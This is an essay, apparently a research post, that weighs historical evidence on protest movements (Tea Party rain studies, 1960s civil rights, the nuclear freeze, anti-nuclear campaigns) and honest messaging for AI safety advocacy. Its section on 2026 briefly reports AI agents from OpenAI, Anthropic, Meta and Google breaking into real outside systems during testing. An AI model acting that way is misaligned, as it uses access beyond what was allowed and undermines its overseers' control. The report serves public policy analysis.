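The Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people came, with lower turnout where it rained. Given how likely rain is in each place, whether it rains on a particular day is close to random, so researchers could compare counties where it rained with similar counties that stayed dry.

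The dry places differed in several ways over the next year and a half:

- They had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers, and their rallies the following April were roughly twice as large.
- Strong support for the Tea Party was about six percentage points higher.
- Republicans gained an extra 1% of the population's votes in the 2010 congressional elections, while the number of Democratic votes hardly changed.
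- Their members of Congress cast about one more conservative vote in 2010 out of 24 that a conservative group scored, and Democratic incumbents were nine points more likely to retire.

When the effect is scaled by attendance, each extra protester brought Republicans about 12 more votes, with a plausible range of 4 to 21. This estimate assumes that rain affected the election only by reducing the crowds. But newspapers also published fewer articles about the movement where it rained, so some of the effect may have come from coverage. The basic result is still solid, because when Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no date produced a combined effect as large.

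The effects stayed local and didn't fade, which suggests that the rallies did more than show politicians what voters already thought. People met there, formed groups and kept working. This supports PauseAI's practice of using each protest to recruit organisers.

*Do protests work?*, a critical review by a donor to PauseAI US, examined five studies of this kind and gave a 90% chance that protests work in at least some settings. Some of the five are unconvincing. The study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed a basic check, because weather in most of the comparison periods the researchers tried also appeared to affect the vote. In the study of the 2017 Women's March, rain didn't predict attendance, so the researchers had to search for other kinds of weather that did.

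The study closest to technology policy looked at the first Earth Day, in April 1970. Where it rained that day, people were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993, and rates of birth defects were higher in the 1980s. Rain on nearby dates predicted neither. The lasting change in attitudes is plausible, but the link to birth defects is harder to believe, because only one of the five pollutants measured, carbon monoxide, was clearly lower in the dry places.

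Tea Party supporters also had a party to vote for. People who want to slow AI don't yet have one, so a protest that makes them more likely to vote may not help any particular candidate.

### Violence in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s compared how different tactics affected white voters. Wasow examined counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election. In counties that were 90% white, the Democratic vote share was about 1.6 percentage points higher near nonviolent protests and 2.2 to 5.4 points lower near protests where protesters were violent. Democrats were by then the party of civil rights, so violence helped the protesters' opponents.

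The finding about violence has better support, because Wasow also used rain to test it. After Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places. Rain in the following week made violent protests less likely, and the analysis implied that these protests lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in nearby counties that were at least 90% white. Rain earlier or later that month had no such effect. For nonviolent protests, Wasow could only compare places that had them with similar places that didn't. *Do protests work?* rates this comparison as low-quality evidence.

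Wasow ran 10,000 simulations of the 1968 election without that April's violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about three-quarters of them. Wasow assumed that every vote Humphrey lost went to Richard Nixon, which probably makes the result look too certain. Ryan Enos, a political scientist quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warned against applying the findings to modern protests, because racial tension in the 1960s was near its peak for the century and the destruction was far greater.

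News coverage probably explains much of why the tactics had different effects. When police attacked peaceful marchers, newspapers wrote about civil rights, and when protesters were violent, they wrote about riots. Polls followed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in July 1964. Public concern had to last long enough for Congress to act, but not for decades. A violent attack on an AI company could waste a similar period of public concern by turning a debate about AI into one about crime.

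### The 3.5% rule

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth compiled data with Maria Stephan on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, and none failed after at least 3.5% of the population had joined its largest event. Campaigners often say that a movement can't fail once it reaches 3.5%, but Chenoweth, who is the source of the figure, treats it as a rule of thumb and has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–14.

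These campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. They often won because soldiers refused orders, officials stopped cooperating or strikes shut down the economy. Protests over AI policy don't threaten a government in these ways. Even if 3.5% of the British population, or about 2.4 million people, marched through London, they couldn't directly stop a company in California from training a model. Movements that reach 3.5% also tend to have the sympathy of many more people who stay at home, so wide support may explain both the turnout and the victory.

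A movement can also influence ordinary politics with less than 3.5% of the population. The Tea Party rallies, for example, attracted at most 0.3% of Americans. For AI, the closest equivalent to soldiers refusing orders would be engineers refusing to build the next model. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster AI chips at Google, resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. A few hundred similar resignations from the right teams might matter more than another 100,000 marchers, at least until AI can do the engineers' jobs.

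### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is probably the closest historical parallel, because it was a mass movement that wanted two rival powers to stop developing a dangerous technology. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short call for a freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union would each stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them, provided the other did too.

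The nuclear freeze campaign grew faster than any AI group has. On 12 June 1982, as many as a million people rallied in New York. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and polls put national support at around 70%. In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

But the freeze resolution wasn't binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported it, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. Many people who favoured a freeze evidently cared more about other issues. In Western Europe, more than a million people marched against new American missiles in October 1983, but the first missiles arrived the following month.

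Neither superpower adopted the freeze, but American policy changed. Reagan's government took office sceptical of arms control. In April 1982 Reagan said a nuclear war could never be won and told protesters "I'm with you", and a few weeks later he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. Congress eventually limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, including the ones Europeans had marched against.

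Historians disagree about who deserves credit for nuclear arms control at the end of the Cold War. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives much of it to the anti-nuclear movement for making hostility to arms control politically damaging. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), emphasises scientists and doctors who worked across the Cold War divide. For example, American seismologists set up instruments near a Soviet test site in 1986 to show that monitoring a test ban was practical. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons and acted on his own convictions. Others credit Gorbachev, or the American military build-up that the movement opposed.

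The timing suggests that the movement doesn't deserve most of the credit for the treaty, since protest peaked in 1982 and 1983 and the breakthrough came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The movement is more likely to have influenced Reagan in 1982, when it was growing fastest and he softened his language and proposed talks. It probably made negotiation more attractive to Reagan, who was already open to it, and scientists had practical proposals ready when Gorbachev wanted them.

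The nuclear freeze campaign is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects a popular demand to become law. It had about as much national support as slowing AI has now, and a far bigger organisation, but it didn't get the policy it asked for.

### What happened in 2026

In 2026 governments and AI companies made several promises within a few months:

- **July:** AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of its own and Hugging Face's systems.
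- **30 July to 9 September:** Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, which it later analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done the same.
- **September:** Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a warning that spread widely. Concern about AI rose sharply in Shor's polls.
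- **Also in September:** Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed to "pace the frontier". Astral Codex Ten described an essay by Amodei as the starting point for a concrete plan.
- **29 September:** AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments.
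- **30 November:** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest stage of building one, by at least six weeks.
- **3 December:** The White House said that six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.

The delay shows that an impressive promise can have a small effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment.

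### Who or what caused the change?

The hacking incidents were probably necessary. Other insiders had already resigned with similar warnings but had far less effect on the public. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later helped write *AI 2027*. By September 2026, people who heard that AI might escape human control had already seen AI systems break into real companies.

But the incidents don't explain the timing. Shor's comparison suggests that salience rose as much around the week of Coxon's resignation as it had over the previous year, which included the July incident. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose far more in the week Coxon left than after the July incident. Both measures suggest that a warning from an insider moved people more than the hacking had. Insiders are persuasive partly because they give up money and status to speak and are hard to dismiss as ignorant of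 the technology.

Arguments made before the alarm probably shaped how politicians responded to it. Mowshowitz reports that MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, of the risk of extinction before the summer's events. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon resigned, a meeting Soares had planned with one representative in Washington grew to include about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do.

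A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI, with witnesses including Kokotajlo and the heads of the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research. A sympathetic observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought that most of the senators understood why letting AI systems build their successors could be dangerous, and that all of them wanted new legislation and tougher liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should make this kind of self-improvement illegal. One observer's impression doesn't show how the senators would vote. Still, the hearing is the best evidence from 2026 for the truth-seeking strategy, because it would have been hard to assemble those witnesses and explanations in a few weeks if researchers hadn't already spent years on this work.

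It is harder to credit organised campaigners with September's agreements. Stop the AI Race's July march drew about 400 people, while the Tea Party's 2009 rallies averaged 815 people per county across 542 counties. The nationwide AI protest was in October, after the company leaders had made their promise and signed the Accord. The July marchers had asked for a similar joint promise, but company leaders had a reason of their own to make one, since it might discourage Congress from passing a stricter law.

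Campaigners have a better case if organised pressure includes more than marches. MIRI deliberately marketed its book to the public, and the book still reached a congressman. A legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. AI company employees are also organising, and some have formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, led by Pamela Mishkin. Companies will find it harder to ignore their own engineers than the same number of strangers outside their offices.

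The most likely explanation is that the incidents made the danger believable, Coxon made it urgent, and earlier research gave politicians something to say about it. The street protests probably contributed little before October. They may matter more now, because public attention could fade as quickly as it did in 1963, and campaigners can keep reminding politicians of the issue after news coverage declines. The evidence for this explanation is mostly timing, which is much weaker than a comparison between rainy and dry counties, because we can't observe what would have happened that summer without Coxon.

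### Promises and laws

By early December, almost everything governments and companies had done since July consisted of voluntary measures, investigations or proposals. Rodriguez's list of the safety community's wins includes a California law that requires the biggest AI companies to report publicly how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That law is binding, but the governor signed it in September 2025, so the events of 2026 can't have caused it. It also doesn't require companies to slow down.

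Rodriguez also mentioned several proposals in Congress to slow the most advanced AI and to ban companies from automating AI research. These would go much further but also cost the companies much more. Rodriguez said Trump has at least claimed to be working on joint safeguards with China's president, Xi Jinping.

Regulators have moved faster than legislators because they can use powers they already have. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over the hacking incidents, and California's attorney general has issued a subpoena to OpenAI, which the company is legally required to respond to. But these cases concern what AI systems have already done, and a law against unauthorised access to computers doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

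The White House is due to set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors will then be able to check the companies against those standards, although the companies have only promised to meet them and are not legally required to.

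## Can a simple public message lead to the right policy?

If governments do what a strong enough movement asks, the result depends on what the movement asks for. Slogans have to be short and AI policy is complicated, so campaigners could win a law that does nothing or makes the danger worse.

### "Pause AI" and "Careful Now"

In autumn 2023 Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, discussed this question with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. A LessWrong user published their conversation as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*.

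Miles had been to one of Elmore's protests with a sign that said "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he fully believed that would fit on a sign. Most activists seemed to him to be shouting something too simple to be true. He thought any policy he might call for had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, so shouting for it felt almost dishonest.

Elmore replied that people who read "Pause AI" on a protest sign understand it as a sign, not a detailed policy. They take away that AI is dangerous, that there is a solution and that they could support it. She thought a slogan could be correct without being specific. "Pause AI" leaves out how long the pause should last and who would enforce it, but a person can sincerely want a pause without having settled either question.

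Her own experience suggests that adding detail doesn't always help. At a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office that September, her message was that the company shouldn't release its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. She thought this was simple, but people misunderstood it in several ways. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly thinking foreign companies couldn't build such powerful models themselves. She came to prefer "Pause AI" because it was hard to mistake for something dangerous, whereas a call for more work on alignment can sound like encouragement to build AI faster.

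Miles also worried that campaigners who argue to win may phrase something persuasively, forget why they phrased it that way and come to believe the distorted version. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin the work, and politics to mud wrestling. He saw three options: stick to the truth, be pragmatic, or switch between the two. He didn't trust himself or anyone else to switch safely. Elmore thought people could, and that rationalists were needlessly afraid of being unable to return to careful thinking.

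By the end, Miles suspected that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was irrational. He still didn't want to do advocacy himself, but he wanted somebody else to.

Elmore is right that a vague statement can be true, but Miles's 20% is harder to dismiss. A doctor can honestly recommend an operation that has a one-in-five chance of making the patient worse, but should mention the risk. Campaigners have no room to mention such a risk on a sign, but they have less excuse for never mentioning it on a website or in a meeting with a legislator, where there is room.

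### Simplifying, omitting and misleading

Much of the argument about honest campaigning runs together three things:

- **Simplifying** means giving less detail, so that what remains is vague but true. "Pause AI" is a simplification.
- **Omitting** means leaving out something the audience might want to know, such as the benefits of the technology or the campaigner's main reason for opposing it.
- **Misleading** means causing people to believe something false, even if every word is accurate.

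An omission is misleading when it leads people to a false belief that the speaker could have foreseen. One test is how supporters would react if they later learned what was left out. If they wouldn't mind, the campaigner probably only simplified, but if they would feel tricked, the campaigner misled them.

A stunt in London shows how accurate quotations can mislead. In October 2023 ControlAI hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square playing a video of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, giving his estimates of the chance of disaster. A message on the back of the truck attacked "responsible scaling", under which AI companies promise to add safeguards or stop if their models become too dangerous. Christiano supported such policies. Habryka, commenting on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), judged that the quotations were accurate and the video was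 decent advocacy, but he worried that people would assume Christiano agreed with the rest of the campaign.

### ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes

A later ControlAI campaign, which ran from December 2023 to June 2024, is a harder case. It called for a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of a person made with AI without that person's consent. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators endorsed the ban and that the group drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

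In 2026 Habryka said he thought the campaign was misleading. He accused ControlAI of exaggerating the problem with cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that it had acted in bad faith because its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour, who later designed the group's briefings for legislators, denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He said the web page used plain language because it was for the public, and the full arguments were in a report. He also defended the campaign's substance, arguing that deepfakes make fraud easier and let people create pornography of others without their consent, which most people find abhorrent whatever they think about extinction.

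Their disagreement covers several separate complaints. The plain language is only simplification, and Alfour is right to defend it.

The numbers are more questionable. In January 2024 ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* said that deepfake fraud had risen by 3,000% in a year and that deepfakes were a growing threat to elections. Without a starting figure, readers can't tell whether the fraud problem is now large. The election warning also looks too strong in hindsight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that in 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI in campaigns, they were apparently trying to improve their materials rather than deceive voters. Many people shared ControlAI's fear at the time, so the warning was probably a mistake rather than a deception, but the group still chose frightening figures and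 left out context that would have made them less alarming.

The complaint about motives is the weakest. ControlAI's 2024 policy report, *Combatting deepfakes*, openly supports regulating AI as a technology rather than only its uses, and the group's *Campaign Statement* demands that the producers of deepfake technology be held to account. ControlAI had also talked about extinction in other campaigns. Alfour has said that it started with short campaigns like this one partly to get funding, which is unflattering but not sinister. A legislator who signed because of abusive images, then learned that ControlAI worried more about extinction, would still have supported a law that did what the campaign said.

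Alfour now holds himself to a stricter standard, and cites the deepfakes campaign as an example of the indirect approach he has abandoned.

In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a federal law that would have made the strictest state rules on advanced AI national, but overridden many other state laws. According to Leicht, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that didn't mention what the bill would do for safety. They linked the bill to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the bill, so this isn't a neutral account. But viewers worried about dangerous AI would surely have wanted to know that the bill would also have regulated it.

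### Are cautious insiders less honest?

Some campaigners say the more moderate messages are the dishonest ones. In their 2023 essay, Leahy and Alfour addressed people who privately thought AI progress should stop but publicly asked for milder measures so that officials would take them seriously. They said that if hiding your beliefs predictably leads others to believe something false, you are lying, whatever your intentions.

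Several of the people they had in mind objected. Christiano said he had never hidden his views and often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. Eric Neyman, who worked with him, said that most people wouldn't call this kind of reticence lying, and that accusations of bad faith make it nearly impossible to continue a discussion. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a policy worker who used to make much the same complaint says she became more sympathetic to insiders after moving to Washington. She still thought that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest.

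If twenty experts think a technology might kill everyone but mention only bias and transparency, the twenty-first will sound like a crank for saying what they all believe. An official who hears from all twenty-one will reasonably but wrongly conclude that most experts aren't very worried.

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, David Manheim (2026) sets the moral argument aside and asks whether softening the message works. To succeed, a speaker has to predict how the audience will react, how opponents will respond to that reaction and how journalists will report it all, and Manheim doubts that anyone can. For years effective altruists talked about technical alignment and "global catastrophes" because extinction sounded too extreme. Then AI improved suddenly, outsiders began talking about extinction without that preparation, and the public listened. The cautious speakers had not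 moved public opinion and had become less ready to say what they thought.

Manheim admits that his account has the benefit of hindsight, that years of building credibility probably helped, and that many effective altruists sounded moderate because their views were moderate. ControlAI got British lawmakers to sign a statement about superintelligence, which supports his main point.

The same argument applies to campaigners who exaggerate. In 2020 some American activists adopted the slogan "Defund the Police", hoping that smaller reforms would look moderate beside it. Opponents attached the slogan to every Democrat, and moderates spent two years distancing themselves from it. Manheim notes that the slogan was unpopular even among Black voters who strongly supported the reforms. Activists who overstate their demands, like insiders who understate their fears, are trying to steer other people's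 reactions, which neither group can do reliably.

A reader objected that some activists really did want to defund the police, so for them the slogan was honest. That's a fair objection, and it shows that a sincere message isn't always a good one. Manheim allows that planning what to say can work when the audience is well defined, feedback is quick, and there are only a few steps between the words and the result. A private briefing for one minister meets those conditions much better than a slogan heard by millions.

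### Nuclear power

Critics of movements often bring up the campaign against nuclear power, and Habryka and Ngo both used it as a warning. The campaign had simple messages and mass support, and in some countries it got much of what it wanted. Burning coal also kills people, mainly through air pollution, so if the campaign led countries to replace reactors with coal plants, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

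Germany provides the clearest evidence. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government closed almost half the country's reactors and promised to close the rest, only months after it had extended their lives. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used data on individual power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports mostly replaced the lost electricity. According to Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Even at the lower estimate, officials would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures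 worthwhile.

Estimates of the harm from not building nuclear plants are much larger and less certain. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) calculated that the slowdown in construction after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. This assumes that construction would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend, adding 389 plants, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the figure literally, and couldn't calculate how many accidents the additional plants might have had.

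One model implies that without the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, nuclear plants would supply about 94% of American generating capacity instead of 18%, which would have prevented around 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tonnes of carbon emissions by 2020. One accident is unlikely to have made so much difference, because rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already led American utilities to cancel many reactors.

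These figures measure the effects of an accident or a government decision, not the effect of the movement itself. Other groups, including coal interests, also wanted fewer reactors, though for different reasons from the campaigners. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians, and the politicians who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. British MPs sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it.

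Two studies come closer to isolating the movement's effect. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants didn't. Some leading environmentalists of the time openly preferred coal as a temporary fuel. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedish voters in places with more Chernobyl fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. These results suggest that the movement raised the cost of nuclear plants and gained votes because of the accident, but they can't show what share of the reactors that were never built it was responsible for.

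The movement warned of a real danger, and fewer reactors meant fewer chances of a meltdown. But Makarin and colleagues found that because democracies built so few new plants, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and old plants have more accidents. The campaigners knew what they wanted to stop, but they had much less control over what would be used instead.

Anyone who wants to pause AI should therefore ask what would replace the paused work. Specialised medical AI would be a good substitute, but a secret military project or a less careful company in another country could be worse than the original. The comparison with nuclear power is weak evidence about whether a pause is right, because reactors turned out to be safer than many protesters feared, and the same may not be true of AI.

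### When an issue picks a side

A good demand can also fail because half the country comes to associate it with the other party. This happened with climate change in the United States, where Republicans became much more sceptical of climate science from the 1990s. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Republicans were reacting against Democratic politicians who championed the science.

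Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with an automated analysis of news coverage. When news stories carried more statements from Democrats in favour of climate science, Republican scepticism rose afterwards. Big Think reports that changes in opinion didn't predict changes in the statements, which makes it less likely that politicians were just following voters. In an experiment, nearly 3,000 adults read about the scientific consensus along with a message from a politician of one party, and the results were consistent with the polling analysis.

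Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, similarly found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news had no effect on whether they doubted evolution, which politicians argue about much less. Many people who reject climate science have therefore heard plenty about it from politicians they distrust, and more publicity of the same kind could increase their doubt.

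Jeffrey Heninger, in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, blames the partisan split over environmentalism on choices that climate scientists and environmentalists made in the 1980s and early 1990s. They allied with Democrats and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen, which gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans. The split didn't make environmentalism more popular, but it made major laws harder to pass and let each new president undo the last one's work. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* says the report's flaws are serious enough that an academic conference should reject it. Errors in Heninger's history would weaken his claim that different alliances would have prevented the split, but not the polling and experimental evidence on party cues.

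American voters hadn't divided over AI in this way by autumn 2026. Shor found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action. A year earlier, a Gallup poll cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* had found that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. The ban's opponents included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn.

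But politicians are starting to give voters cues. The White House memo against effective altruists gave Republicans a reason to distrust AI safety, and some campaigners might give them another. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests going to town halls, unions and churches, and working with movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. Fear of concentrated power could unite a wide coalition, but Republicans may not see a group that marches with No Kings as neutral. *The current AI strategic landscape* says a split between left and right is almost inevitable and would be a disaster. It lists ways to interest right-wing voters, but its writer, also a campaigner, doesn't want to pretend to be conservative. The better answer is probably to find conservatives who already care about AI safety and let them make the case.

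Political spending can also cause a backlash. The AI industry has a political network, Leading the Future, and safety advocates have their own, Public First. Leicht says that well-publicised industry spending has led some candidates to stop talking about AI. He expects AI company employees to become very rich when their companies go public, and to spend some of the money on safety. He thinks that giving it all to a few visible groups would provoke opponents, so he would spread it across many organisations with different politics.

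### "Don't build an AI safety movement"

Leicht had already made a broader case against movements in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), arguing that AI safety is particularly unsuited to a movement, even from the standpoint of people who mainly want to reduce the danger.

His first reason is that the right policy keeps changing. If campaigners had built a movement around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. A few experts can change their minds quickly, but thousands of people who have marched for a demand may see changing it as betrayal.

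Supporters also can't see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could track the number of deaths. A campaign for laws to prevent extinction has no similar measure. Even an apparent success, such as companies no longer releasing their best models, could be a failure if they kept using those models in secret. Leicht expects that without a measure of progress, anger at technology companies will take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy supporters with any AI law, including a useless one.

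He also thinks organised campaigns make genuine concern look fake. The 99 senators acted because they believed voters really opposed the ban on state laws. If safety groups had spent months organising those voters, the ban's supporters could have dismissed them as a front. Finally, one embarrassing protest could damage experts who had nothing to do with it. Research on radical flanks suggests that extreme groups can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but safety researchers and protesters often share funders.

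Part of this prediction has come true. Dossier's hostile article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* describes Humans First as a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to win over the right. Irreplaceable has faced a similar accusation. But public concern about AI rose steeply in 2026, so the accusations can't have damaged it as much as Leicht feared. The White House's attack on effective altruists suggests that opponents would have targeted the money behind AI safety even without marches.

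The campaigner John Sherman replied by asking whether any mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses and the simple messages they need. Leicht answered that he did not object to people getting involved, only to organisations manufacturing their involvement. Another reader pointed out that movements do change their demands. For example, many campaigners for Britain to leave the European Union later regrouped around new complaints under the same leader. The reader admitted that this kind of expansion rarely produces good policy. Transformer argues, more practically, that safety advocates may be unable to win without recruiting more widely.

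Leicht would instead support many narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. Encode, for example, is a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups are harder to take over and less likely to embarrass researchers. But if a funder supports them mainly because it worries about extinction, they raise the same question of omitted motives as ControlAI's deepfakes campaign. They also tend to win laws about their own issues, which may do nothing to slow the development of the most dangerous systems.

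### How much extra influence would make up for a worse demand?

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a small, careful movement has an 80% chance of demanding the right policy, which matches Miles's guess that there was at least a 20% chance of a policy making things worse. If the movement grows, its message gets simpler and the chance falls to 60%. If p is the chance that the demand is right, and h is the harm a wrong policy does compared with the good a right one does, then:

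expected benefit = influence × (p − (1 − p) × h)

If a wrong policy does as much harm as a right one does good, h is 1. The small movement achieves 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for each unit of influence, and the large one achieves only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The movement must therefore more than triple its influence before growth is worthwhile. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| If a wrong demand succeeds, it does | Benefit per unit of influence at 80% | Benefit per unit of influence at 60% | Influence must grow by a factor of more than |
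|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much harm as a right one does good | 0.4 | −0.2 | No growth is enough |
| Equal harm | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Half as much harm | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 |
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Half as much good | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |

If any slowing down helps, the last row applies, and the movement needs only about 13% more influence. Elmore's view is close to this, since she thinks most conceivable versions of a pause would be good. One reader of her conversation with Miles added that there are many more ways to slow a technology than to speed it up, so a clumsy push in roughly the right direction may be enough.

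A small movement may be able to triple its influence without much difficulty. PauseAI's London protests grew from about 20 people to several hundred or more in two and a half years, although attendance is a poor measure of influence. A bigger worry is that growth might make the movement too unlikely to demand the right policy. If a wrong policy does as much harm as a right one does good, growth makes the movement harmful on average once its chance of being right drops below 50%. If a wrong policy does twice as much harm, that threshold rises to 67%.

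So it matters a great deal whether a badly designed pause would be useless or dangerous. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised one danger in a reply to Leahy and Alfour. If companies stop training larger models but chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ends. Greenblatt thought a pause on making the hardware would be much better but extremely hard to achieve. A pause in only one country could also give the lead to whoever cares least about safety. Stop the AI Race's demand for a joint pause partly addresses this second problem. The demand doesn't mention chips, which would be hard to cover in a short slogan.

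## Who has the standing to decide?

Even if a small, careful movement had an 80% chance of demanding the right policy on AI, people who have to live with that policy could still ask what entitles the movement's members to choose for everyone else. The question also matters in practice, because people tend to resist a group they think is taking power it has no right to, even if its policies are good.

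### Power and the resistance to it

Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase their power, whether or not they are selfish. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire people who worry about AI, and keep some research secret. Every effective group does this kind of thing to some extent, but Ngo thought the AI safety community did so more than most advocacy groups because it cares a great deal about results, believes it has little time, and concentrates on elites.

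Outsiders can't easily tell a selfless bid for power from a selfish one, so they ask who would gain it. Ngo considered this a sensible habit, since people often invent noble reasons for what benefits them. He thought it caused some of the hostility to the community, including conspiratorial journalism, attacks on billionaire philanthropy and a movement to speed up AI.

He suggested three changes:

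- **Legitimacy:** do more to inform the public, and design ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI.
- **Competence:** worry less about whether officials already fear AI and more about whether they can handle a confusing crisis, since events will alarm them soon enough.
- **Modesty:** stop feeling responsible for ensuring that everything goes well, because people who feel that way try to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

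Will Aldred replied that the community could also get better at winning power struggles. Another reader doubted that competent officials would be enough, and thought the community needed people in power who shared its goals. Lukas Gloor pointed out that officials who don't take AI risk seriously probably lack an important kind of competence. Ngo agreed, but said people who do take it seriously tend to lack a different kind, because people who are good with abstract ideas are often bad at acting in fast-moving situations.

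Readers again asked Ngo to disclose that he worked at OpenAI, and one said that much of what he called power-seeking consisted of people trying to restrain companies like his. That is a fair complaint about his choice of target, but it doesn't refute his argument, which applies to the companies too. His comparison with other advocacy groups is weaker. Critics named environmental organisations with far bigger lobbying budgets, and Ngo admitted he wasn't sure.

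Readers also argued about MIRI, which had once hoped that somebody would use a safe, powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Habryka insisted that MIRI wanted to design such a system but not use it itself. Ngo answered that outsiders would react to the power itself and ignore such assurances.

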